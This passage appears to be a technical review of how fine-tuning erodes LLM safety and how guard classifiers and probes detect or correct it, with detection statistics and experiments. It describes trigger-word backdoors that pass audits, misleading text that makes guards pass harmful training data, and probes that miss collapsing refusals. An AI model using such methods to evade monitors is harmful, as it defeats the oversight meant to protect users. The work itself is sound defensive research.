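# Guard classifiers as monitors and correctives for safety loss during fine-tuning

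## What fine-tuning does to safety, and where a guard model can watch

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for one job such as answering support tickets or solving maths problems. Most chat models have already had safety training, in which their developers teach them to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud. Fine-tuning can undo that training, so that the model gives harmful answers to requests it used to refuse. This rise in harmful compliance is called safety loss.

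A guard model is a classifier, usually a small language model, that labels a request or a response safe or unsafe. Developers first built guard models to screen conversations with finished chatbots. Researchers now also use them during fine-tuning to filter the training data, weight the training loss, serve as a training target, or test the model at intervals. A guard's usefulness in these roles depends on which text it classifies. If it scores only the training data, its scores can stay the same while the model becomes less safe.

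### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model ought to give. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to make those answers more probable, which means minimising

loss(θ) = − Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ)

over all examples. The formula has no term for safety. The loss falls as the model reproduces the given answers more closely, whatever happens meanwhile to its answers on other prompts.

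Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, where the correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This takes fewer computing resources and confines the change to a few directions.

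In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example answers. A reward function scores the responses, and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward favours harmful responses, the model becomes unsafe. *Bait* (2026), which proposes a defence against this, reports that reinforcement learning on a harmful reward is more destructive than supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, because the model keeps its capability but stops refusing harmful requests. It also reports that several concurrent studies agree.

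### How safety loss shows itself

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave one of the first demonstrations that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, and most later work builds on it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface on ten harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The share of test instructions to which the model gave a maximally harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps on ten examples.

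They then took the harm out of the data. Ten hand-written examples taught the model a new identity, an "absolutely obedient agent", and contained nothing that OpenAI's moderation tool or a GPT-4 judge would flag. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate still rose from 0% to 87.3% after ten passes over them. Even Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, did damage with no ill intent on anyone's part: one pass raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. (The starting rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

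Newer models have not outgrown the problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca and measured how many harmful requests it then answered:

| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |

One caveat to the 75.4% is that these runs used a higher learning rate than the official Llama-2 recipe followed for Alpaca by Qi and colleagues, who had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches make safety loss worse. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after only 100 examples, so the training harmed general ability as well as safety. Guo and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest commercial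 models behave the same way.

Both runs in the table used 100 Alpaca examples, but one model ended up answering three quarters of the harmful requests and the other almost none. A guard's scores on those examples would have given no basis for treating the runs differently. The outcome depends partly on which weights may move and how far, and that information isn't in the data.

### From tokens to a score

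*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that most guard models still follow. The guard is an ordinary language model, here Llama2-7b, fine-tuned on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. It receives a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's reply. It first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated.

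Assessing a request and assessing a response are different tasks. When a model refuses a harmful request, the request is unsafe but the response is safe. The distinction matters during fine-tuning because safety loss shows only in the response.

The guard also yields a number. A language model assigns every possible next token a raw score, its logit, before it picks one. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) takes the logits of the two verdict tokens and computes

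safety estimate = exp(safe) / (exp(safe) + exp(unsafe)) = σ(safe − unsafe)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the logits counts. If "safe" has a logit of 3 and "unsafe" a logit of 1, the estimate is σ(2), or about 0.88; swap them and it is 0.12. Whoever runs the guard picks a threshold and flags everything below it. The same calculation on an unfinished response gives the STAR score, an estimate of how safe the response is so far.

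The estimate depends on the guard's list of categories. When training their guard, Inan and colleagues took some harmful examples, deleted every violated category from the list, and changed the label to "safe". A guard trained this way therefore treats harms outside its list as safe.

A probe is a much smaller classifier. It reads a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally on the way to its next token. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, take the activation vector h at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and fit a logistic regression:

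risk = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b are learned from prompts labeled harmful or harmless. Across the models tested, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.9, meaning that it gives a random harmful case a higher risk than a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. A probe adds almost no computation if the model is already processing the prompt. However, it is fitted to one model's activations, while a guard model can read text from any source.

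### Measures and test sets

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. Qi and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the 100 harmful answers from one of their attacks. It flagged 21, so its recall was 21% and its false negative rate was 79%. Their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, but so would a program that flags everything, so this result doesn't show that the judge is a perfect classifier. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a classifier flags, has to be measured on a separate set of harmless examples. Changing a classifier's threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other.

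Attack success rate describes the model and not the classifier. It is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully:

attack success rate = (responses judged unsafe) / (harmful requests tested)

The term "attack success rate" is standard even when nobody is attacking the model. A safety score is the share of responses judged safe, so with the same judge and the same requests, the two add up to 100%. The judge is usually another language model, and its cut-off varies from paper to paper, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only responses that score 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with a lower cut-off, and reports that a safety-trained Mistral model went from 0.06% harmful responses to 75.4% after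 further training on Alpaca.

The KL penalty measures movement. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible next tokens:

KL = Σ p(token) × log( p(token) / q(token) )

Here p belongs to the model in training and q to the reference model, the frozen safety-trained model from which fine-tuning starts. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Suppose the reference model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" the other 10%. If fine-tuning swaps those probabilities, the divergence at that token is about 1.76. Adding the divergence, multiplied by a weight, to the training loss pulls the model back towards the reference.

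The penalty applies to harmful and useful changes in the model alike, so a heavy one also slows learning of the task. In the version that Goel and colleagues use, the penalty is averaged over the prompts in the fine-tuning data. If those are all maths problems, it directly restrains the model's responses to maths problems but affects its responses to malware requests only indirectly.

Four test sets come up again and again:

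- **HEx-PHI:** 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Qi and colleagues drew from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies.
- **AdvBench:** 520 harmful requests, a common target in research on jailbreaks.
- **GSM8K:** grade-school maths word problems, which serve both as harmless fine-tuning data and as a test of whether the model learned the task.
- **MMLU:** multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects, a check on general capability.

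### What a classifier can read

During fine-tuning there are four things to point a classifier at.

| What the classifier reads | What its score can change | Does it observe the changing model? |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples | Drop examples; reweight the loss on all or part of an example | No. The scores can be computed before training starts |
| The frozen reference model's activations | Drop examples; reweight the loss or tighten the KL penalty | No. The same prompt gets the same score at every step |
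| The trained model's sampled outputs | Stop the run or roll back to an earlier checkpoint; reweight the loss | Yes, on the prompts sampled |
| The trained model's activations | Stop or roll back; reweight the loss; serve as a training target | Yes, but what the model represents and what it does can come apart |

Reading the training examples catches openly harmful data, the kind behind the 88.8% result. It helps little with harmless-looking data that erodes safety. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a language model judge to pick out and remove the least safe fifth of a large training set, and the finished models were hardly any safer.

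A probe on the reference model detects harmful intent in the prompts, based on how the model represented them before fine-tuning began. This helps decide which batches need a tight KL penalty. Because the probe produces a new score for every batch, it is easy to mistake for a monitor of the run, and Goel and colleagues describe their framework as one that "continuously estimates safety risk during fine-tuning". But their probe's score changes from step to step only because the prompts change, so it would be the same even if the model in training had completely lost the ability to refuse.

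Their alternative is a judge that scores text generated by both the reference model and the one in training. This does detect the change, but how much of it depends on the prompts. Safety loss appears in answers to harmful requests, so answers to a maths dataset's own questions will mostly contain maths. Adding a separate set of harmful test requests helps, but it can still miss safety loss that appears only with particular wording. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals together with 100 harmful answers whose prompts ended in three trigger words. On plain test requests the harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's, so an auditor who did not know the trigger words would have passed the model. With the trigger words added, the rate was 63.3%.

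The trained model's activations look like the best place to watch, since reading them takes little compute and they belong to the model that is changing. But a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply with it. Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of a safety-trained model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance now rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final-layer activation from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern after reinforcement learning on a harmful reward, with models complying with harmful requests while largely keeping their explicit judgments that such requests are unsafe. A probe that detects harmful requests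 could therefore stay accurate while refusals collapse. To catch safety loss, a probe has to predict what the model will do with the request, and someone has to check that it still does so as the activations shift.

### Detection and correction

Detection means finding out that the model has become less safe. Correction means changing the training or the model to make it safer. Either can be done without the other, though papers on guard models often conflate them. A data filter and a fixed-weight KL penalty both correct without detecting whether the model has become less safe, and the KL penalty doesn't need a classifier. Zhang and colleagues did only detection when they ran Llama Guard 3 over their trained models' AdvBench answers, because they measured the unsafe rate but left the models unchanged.

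The judge that Goel and colleagues use connects the two. Its score sets the balance in

total loss = (1 − β) × task loss + β × KL penalty

where β rises with the risk. Stopping the run is a cruder link, and rolling back to an earlier checkpoint throws away whatever the model had learned of its task since then.

There is a case for simply detecting safety loss and then repairing it. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The models were small and the damage was accidental, and the repair took few examples because the models still had the underlying ability to refuse. On that evidence, the serious mistake is releasing a model without noticing the loss.

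## How much drift an imperfect guard can detect: the arithmetic

Even a mediocre guard would detect a large loss of safety, like the one Guo and colleagues caused with 100 Alpaca examples, from a few dozen responses. Small losses are harder to detect, and so are losses in which the new harmful answers look different from the old ones. Before training starts, a developer can work out much of this from the guard's error rates and the number of responses it will classify.

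### From the harmful share to the flag rate

Let p be the share of a model's responses, on some fixed set of test prompts, that are truly harmful. The guard flags a share q. Some of those flags are harmful responses that it caught, and the rest are harmless responses that it flagged by mistake:

q = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

A guard with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1% flags about 1.4% of responses (q) when 0.5% of them are harmful (p). Harmful responses contribute 0.45 percentage points to the flag rate and harmless ones contribute 0.995, so more than two thirds of the flags are false. If p then quadruples to 2%, q rises to about 2.8%, which is slightly less than double.

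Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way. The correction fails when recall equals the false positive rate, because the guard then flags harmful and harmless responses equally often and q carries no information about p.

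Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They simulated a judge that marked 90% of correct answers as correct and 70% of incorrect answers as incorrect. For all but a few values of the true accuracy, the 95% confidence intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained it. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

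When harm is rare, the false positive rate needs more careful measurement than the false negative rate, because most flags are false. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, and its standard error is larger, at 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. A corrected figure is negative when the flag rate is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 as a judge with a false positive rate of 3.2%, sets the estimate to zero in such cases.

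Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a budget of human labels between harmless and harmful responses. For the guard above, at a flag rate of 2.8%, the best split under their rule is roughly eleven labelled harmless responses for every harmful one.

Comparing two checkpoints is more forgiving than estimating p for one of them. If the error rates stay constant,

change in q = (recall − false positive rate) × change in p

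so a developer who only wants to know whether p has gone up doesn't need the exact false positive rate. The false flags still add noise, and that noise determines how many responses the comparison needs.

### How many responses a comparison needs

Suppose a developer samples n responses from the reference model and n from a later checkpoint, and tests whether the second flag rate is higher. A one-sided 5% test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Power is the chance of detecting a real rise, and 80% is a common target. The usual approximation is

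n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. For the rise from 0.5% to 2%, this works out at roughly 1,400 responses per checkpoint. Other guards and other rises give very different numbers:

| Guard | Rise in harmful share | Flag rate | Responses per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.5% to 2% | 0.5% to 2.0% | 680 |
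| Recall 0.9, false positive rate 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 1.4% to 2.8% | 1,400 |
| Recall 0.45, false positive rate 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 1.2% to 1.9% | 4,300 |
| Recall 0.9, false positive rate 5% | 0.5% to 2% | 5.4% to 6.7% | 4,300 |
| Recall 0.9, false positive rate 1% | 0.5% to 1% | 1.4% to 1.9% | 10,200 |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% weakens drift detection here as much as losing half the recall. A developer who lowers the guard's threshold to catch more harm can therefore end up with a worse detector of drift. In the last row, reliably detecting a doubling of harm from a low base takes over 10,000 responses per checkpoint.

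The reference model never changes, so the developer can sample it heavily once and reuse the result. With its flag rate known almost exactly, detecting the rise from 0.5% to 2% takes only about 630 responses from a later checkpoint. That is still more than the number of prompts in HEx-PHI or AdvBench. The developer can reach that number by sampling several answers per prompt, but this measures the model's behaviour on those prompts and gives little information about others.

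### When recall falls as harm rises

All of these sample sizes assume that the guard's recall stays the same during fine-tuning. Suppose instead that p doubles from 2% to 4% while recall halves from 0.9 to 0.45:

before: 0.9 × 2% + 1% × 98% = 2.78%

after: 0.45 × 4% + 1% × 96% = 2.76%

The model is twice as harmful, but the flag rate has fallen slightly, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal the increase in harm. The correction doesn't help either if it uses the old recall, because it estimates p at 1.98%.

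Recall can halve like this without any change to the guard, because it is an average over different kinds of harmful response and depends on how common each kind is. For example, a guard might catch every plainly worded harmful answer and miss every one written as a customer-service script. If plain harmful answers make up 1.8% of all responses before fine-tuning and scripted ones 0.2%, recall is 0.9. If fine-tuning on customer-service data then raises the scripted ones to 2.2% and leaves the plain ones at 1.8%, recall falls to 0.45, and the guard detects none of the increase in harmful responses. Real guards also have blind spots, though less clear-cut ones. Llama Guard, for example, has one for harms outside its category list.

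Recall measured on the original model's outputs is therefore a poor basis for correcting a later checkpoint's flag rate. Edwards and colleagues require error rates that are "transportable" to the population under study. For language-model judges, Lee and colleagues likewise require that the chance of each verdict, given the true label, be the same in the calibration data and the test data. Their correction tolerates a change in p, which is useful for studying drift. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with estimators that have lower variance, but Lee and colleagues show that common alternatives become biased when the true rate differs between the calibration set and the test set. None of these methods protects against a change in the kind of harm.

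A safety-trained model also produces few harmful outputs for measuring the guard's recall. If 0.5% of its responses are harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about 50 harmful ones. Developers can add harmful answers from other models or public datasets, but then they are measuring recall on text that neither checkpoint wrote.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a correction can mislead when it uses the same error rates for different models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points behind). The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and the correction magnified the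 resulting error. The task was grading answers for correctness, and two unrelated models probably differ more than two checkpoints of one run do, so the 33-point figure doesn't indicate how large the error would be in fine-tuning. The mechanism is the same, though, and Fiedler shows that the error grows in proportion to 1 / (recall − false positive rate), so it is largest for a weak guard.

In the extreme case, the flag rate is zero and the correction has no signal to use. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The judge had noted many such problems, but the developers had never connected its scores to the gate.

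A rise in the guard's false positive rate can look like a loss of safety. If fine-tuning on medical text fills the model's harmless answers with drug names, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2.3% as a result, the flag rate rises from 1.4% to 2.7% even though the share of harmful answers has not changed.

This failure would not show up in the guard's scores, however many were collected. People can detect it by labelling a small sample of fresh responses from the checkpoint under test, including responses that the guard passed. In the customer-service example, about 2.3% of unflagged responses are harmful after fine-tuning, up from 0.2% before. A random sample of 130 unflagged responses would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful response, compared with 23% for a sample of the same size from the earlier model.

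If people have to label responses at every checkpoint anyway, the guard may add little to the estimate of p. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when using labels to calibrate a judge gives a more precise estimate than using them to measure the rate directly. For the guard with recall 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1%, the two methods are equally precise when about 1.4% of responses are harmful. Below that share, counting the harmful responses among the labelled ones is more precise.

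### Harms too rare to turn up

Some harms matter even at very low rates, such as usable instructions for a chemical weapon. The chance that a behaviour with rate p appears at least once in n independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses, the chance of sampling at least one case reaches 95% at about 30,000 responses. If the guard catches 90% of cases, a 95% chance of at least one true flag takes about 33,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, those 33,000 responses would produce about 330 false flags and about three true ones. Someone would have to read all the flagged responses to tell them apart.

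The formula can also be reversed to give the highest harmful rate compatible with a clean result. With zero harmful responses out of n, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates this bound for public test sets. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. For the largest suite reviewed there, with 2,100 prompts, the bound is one in 701. A model that gives a harmful response once in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of a clean AdvBench run. These figures assume a perfect judge. If the guard has a recall of 0.45, zero flags on AdvBench are compatible with a harmful rate of nearly 1.3%.

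Measuring how close the model comes to failing on each prompt gets more information from a limited set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each prompt the probability that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. This probability can be well above zero even for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses. They transform the probabilities so that the upper tail should be roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of prompts, fit a line through the ten highest values, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

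Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, though it is better than assigning every refusal a probability of zero. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it can't account for a trigger phrase that nobody has tried. Most of the experiments read the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, so a guard would have little role in them.

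### Testing at every checkpoint

A developer who monitors a run will test many checkpoints, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no drift at all, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Tests that reuse the same reference sample are not fully independent, which changes the overall false-alarm rate, but false alarms still accumulate as the test is repeated. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise an alarm on a stable model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on streams of scores from a language-model judge. A conventional test at the 5% level, repeated at every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

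The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 checkpoints, each test gets 0.25%, and the number of responses needed per checkpoint rises from about 1,400 to about 3,100. The developer must also choose the number of tests in advance.

A sequential test instead allows a look after every response. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the flag rate is still 1.445%, its value for the reference model. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on a rise to 2.78%. The wealth changes after each response by a factor of

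- 2.78 / 1.445 ≈ 1.92 if the guard flags it
- 97.22 / 98.555 ≈ 0.986 if the guard passes it

The developer raises the alarm if the wealth reaches 20. If the flag rate hasn't changed, these factors average exactly 1, so the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. To limit the false alarm rate to α, the developer sets the threshold at 1/α. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a test of this type had a false alarm rate of 4.2% when the experimenter could stop as soon as the evidence looked strong enough.

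If the flag rate has risen to 2.78%, the wealth reaches 20 after 600 to 740 responses on average. The test is much slower to detect drift that begins late. During 5,000 responses from a stable model, the wealth typically shrinks to a few billionths, and the test would then need more than 4,000 further responses to raise the alarm. Restarting the wealth at 1 for every checkpoint avoids this, but the restarts must share the 5% false-alarm probability. With 20 checkpoints, the threshold rises from 20 to 400, and the average detection time rises to between 1,200 and 1,350 responses.

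*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible version that doesn't require guessing the size of the rise in advance. The original model and the changed one both answer each prompt, and a classifier scores the answers. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, learns which scores distinguish the two models and uses this to set the next bet. The user can set a tolerance so that the test ignores differences below a chosen size.

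The test was tried on three safety-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten deliberately corrupted checkpoints of each, with a toxicity classifier scoring the answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it detected even the checkpoints closest to the original within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

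The guarantee covers only false alarms about a change in the scores. If a harmless change of style shifts the scores, the resulting alarm doesn't count as false. In the example where harm doubles and recall halves, a test on yes-or-no flags would find nothing. Richter and colleagues' test uses graded scores, so it could still detect this kind of drift if the missed harmful answers scored even slightly higher than harmless ones.

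Li deals with a related problem, a judge that changes when its provider updates it. Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. The answers never change, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge. But the set includes no new answers from a model in training, so this check can't reveal that the model has begun to write harmful answers of a kind that the judge misses.

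## Experiments that filter the training data with a guard

The simplest way to use a guard in fine-tuning is to run it over the training data beforehand and throw out whatever it flags. Papers on fine-tuning call this rejection sampling, and it takes three steps:

1. Give the guard one training example, with the prompt and the answer together.
2. Drop the example if the guard labels it unsafe.
3. After checking the whole dataset this way, fine-tune on what is left with the ordinary loss.

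The guard's error rates determine how much harmful data gets through. Suppose 1% of a dataset of 100,000 examples is harmful. A guard with a false negative rate of 3% leaves 30 harmful examples in the data, and one with a rate of 18% leaves 180. If the false positive rate is 1%, either guard also removes 990 harmless examples. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they didn't mix those ten with harmless data. A large dataset may not dilute the effect of harmful examples, because earlier work cited by Reddy and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model stayed nearly constant as datasets grew.

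### How much damage the missed examples do

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tests rejection sampling on PureBad, a dataset in which every example is harmful. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives its size as 100 examples, so a guard that misses 3% of PureBad lets through about three. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained for ten passes over the examples the guard kept, and GPT-4o then judged its answers to the 520 AdvBench requests.

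| Filter | Harmful examples left in | AdvBench safety score | Unsafe answers out of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | none | 90.19% | 51 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 3 | 79.23% | 108 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 18 | 56.35% | 227 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, misleading text added to the data | 22 | 26.92% | 380 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, misleading text added to the data | 34 | 14.81% | 443 |
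| No filter | 100 | 3.27% | 503 |

The three harmful examples that Granite Guardian missed were enough to double the number of unsafe answers. In the rows with misleading text, the researchers had added text to every harmful answer to make a guard classify it as safe, which raised Granite Guardian's misses from 3 to 34. On HEx-PHI, those 34 examples reduced safety about as much as the full set of 100, with safety scores of 3.63% and 4.85% respectively.

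The number of missed examples doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. Safety fell 23 points when misses rose from 3 to 18, but another 29 points when they rose from 18 to 22. The guards missed different examples, and the model also learned from the added text. Some of the difference may be chance, since the paper gives one figure per setting without error bars. The paper also suggests that guards miss different amounts because their developers trained them on different harm categories and policies.

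Rejection sampling still beat several more complicated defences in this test. Deep Token, which holds the first few tokens of each answer close to the reference model, reached 51.54% on AdvBench. Safe LoRA, which projects the LoRA correction onto the difference between the weights of the chat model and its base model, reached only 3.88%. Hsu and colleagues, who developed Safe LoRA, had reported a far better result with a different model and a different test. After training on PureBad, their Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Such mismatches are common. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) found that over 60% of 24 recent defences had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence had used. This comparison therefore shows the advantage of rejection sampling only for one small model and one dataset.

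Adding trusted safe examples to the training data made the filter much more effective:

| Defence on PureBad | HEx-PHI safety score | AdvBench safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe examples only | 46.36% | 68.65% |
| Filter only | 56.36% | 79.23% |
| Both | 91.52% | 99.23% |

With both the filter and the safe data, the model ended up safer than before fine-tuning. This is likely because the examples of safe behaviour counteracted the few examples the filter missed, which made up the entire training set when the filter was used alone. Someone has to collect the safe data, however, and the paper mentions cost and over-refusal as reasons a provider might not have any.

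PureBad represents the data a malicious user would submit. To test a case closer to an ordinary customer, *Shape it Up!* replaced 5% of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with PureBad examples. Fine-tuning on this mixture cut the AdvBench safety score to 4.23%. Filtering the mixture with Granite Guardian raised the score to only 55.19%, compared with 79.23% when the same guard filtered the all-harmful dataset. The cause of this gap is unclear because the paper doesn't separate the damage done by harmful examples the guard missed from any damage done by the maths problems. The maths problems are a plausible cause, since harmless data can also erode safety.

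Rejection sampling also keeps or drops each example whole, even when only part of the answer is harmful, and better recall would not fix this. *Shape it Up!* proposes STAR-DSS, which instead gives each part of an answer its own weight in the loss.

### Harmless-looking data that erodes safety

Even a perfect guard would not prevent the kind of safety loss that Qi and colleagues caused by fine-tuning on Alpaca, because such data contains nothing for the guard to flag.

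He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, asked whether some harmless examples do more of this damage than others. Their method uses gradients. The gradient g(z) of a training example z is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how quickly the loss on z rises as that weight increases. Training on z moves the weights a small step against the gradient. If h is some other example, such as a harmful request with a harmful answer, the loss on h changes by roughly

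change in loss on h ≈ − learning rate × g(z) · g(h)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on z lowers the loss on h. This makes the harmful answer more probable, even if z is about an unrelated subject. For example, training on a numbered list of picnic tips might make the model more likely to start any reply with a numbered list, including replies to requests it should refuse.

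He, Xia and Henderson score each example by

score(z) = g(z) · g(harmful answers) − g(z) · g(refusals)

where both comparison gradients are averages over the same harmful instructions, paired once with harmful answers and once with refusals. Subtracting the second term removes whatever the two kinds of answer have in common. The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each answer.

Training on the 100 harmless-looking examples with the highest scores led the model to comply with over 70% of the harmful requests tested, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples from the same data. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were common among the high-scoring examples. The damage is therefore concentrated in a small part of the data, which a filter could in principle remove if it scored something other than harmful content.

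### Scoring the shift towards compliance

In *DataShield* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues filter training data by scoring how far each answer would push the model towards complying with requests in general. They chose this measure after comparing Llama-3-8B's activations before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Afterwards, the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had shifted towards compliance.

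The method has three stages:

1. **Find the direction of compliance.** Take 100 harmful prompts from PureBad, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Average the model's activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers. The result is a vector v for each layer.
2. **Choose a layer.** For each layer, compute how much of the variation along v comes from the difference between the two kinds of answer, as opposed to variation within each kind. Keep the layer where this fraction is highest. It was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B.
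3. **Score the training data.** For each training prompt, compute

score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

where h is the average activation over the answer's tokens in the chosen layer. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so the activation at the last token of the prompt stands in for it.

A high score means the training answer is more compliant than what the model would have written, so even a harmless answer can score high. One high-scoring example is a long, personal answer to a question about parenting, while "Is the following statement true or false: cat's have wings?" scores low.

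To compare this score with a guard's, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used each to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from one end of the ranking. The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was 12.75%.

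| 1,000 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 36.75% | 37.00% |
| Rated safest by Llama Guard 3 | 18.75% | 66.75% |
| Rated least safe by Llama Guard 3 | 43.75% | 82.50% |
| Lowest DataShield scores | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| Highest DataShield scores | 63.75% | 91.00% |

On Alpaca, the guard's ranking was somewhat useful. On Dolly, keeping only the examples the guard rated safest produced a less safe model than picking examples at random. The same happened on Dolly with Llama-3.1 (55.25% against 21.50%) and Qwen2.5 (51.00% against 26.75%). Llama Guard 3 also judged the finished models' answers, but this is unlikely to explain the poor result on Dolly. If the guard has blind spots, it would miss the same kinds of harm in the training data and in the answers, which would make its own filter look better than it is.

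Keeping 1,000 examples out of a whole dataset is a drastic filter. In a more realistic test, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from each dataset and removed the fifth with the highest scores. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose attack success rate on DirectHarm4 started at 11.00%, the results were:

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
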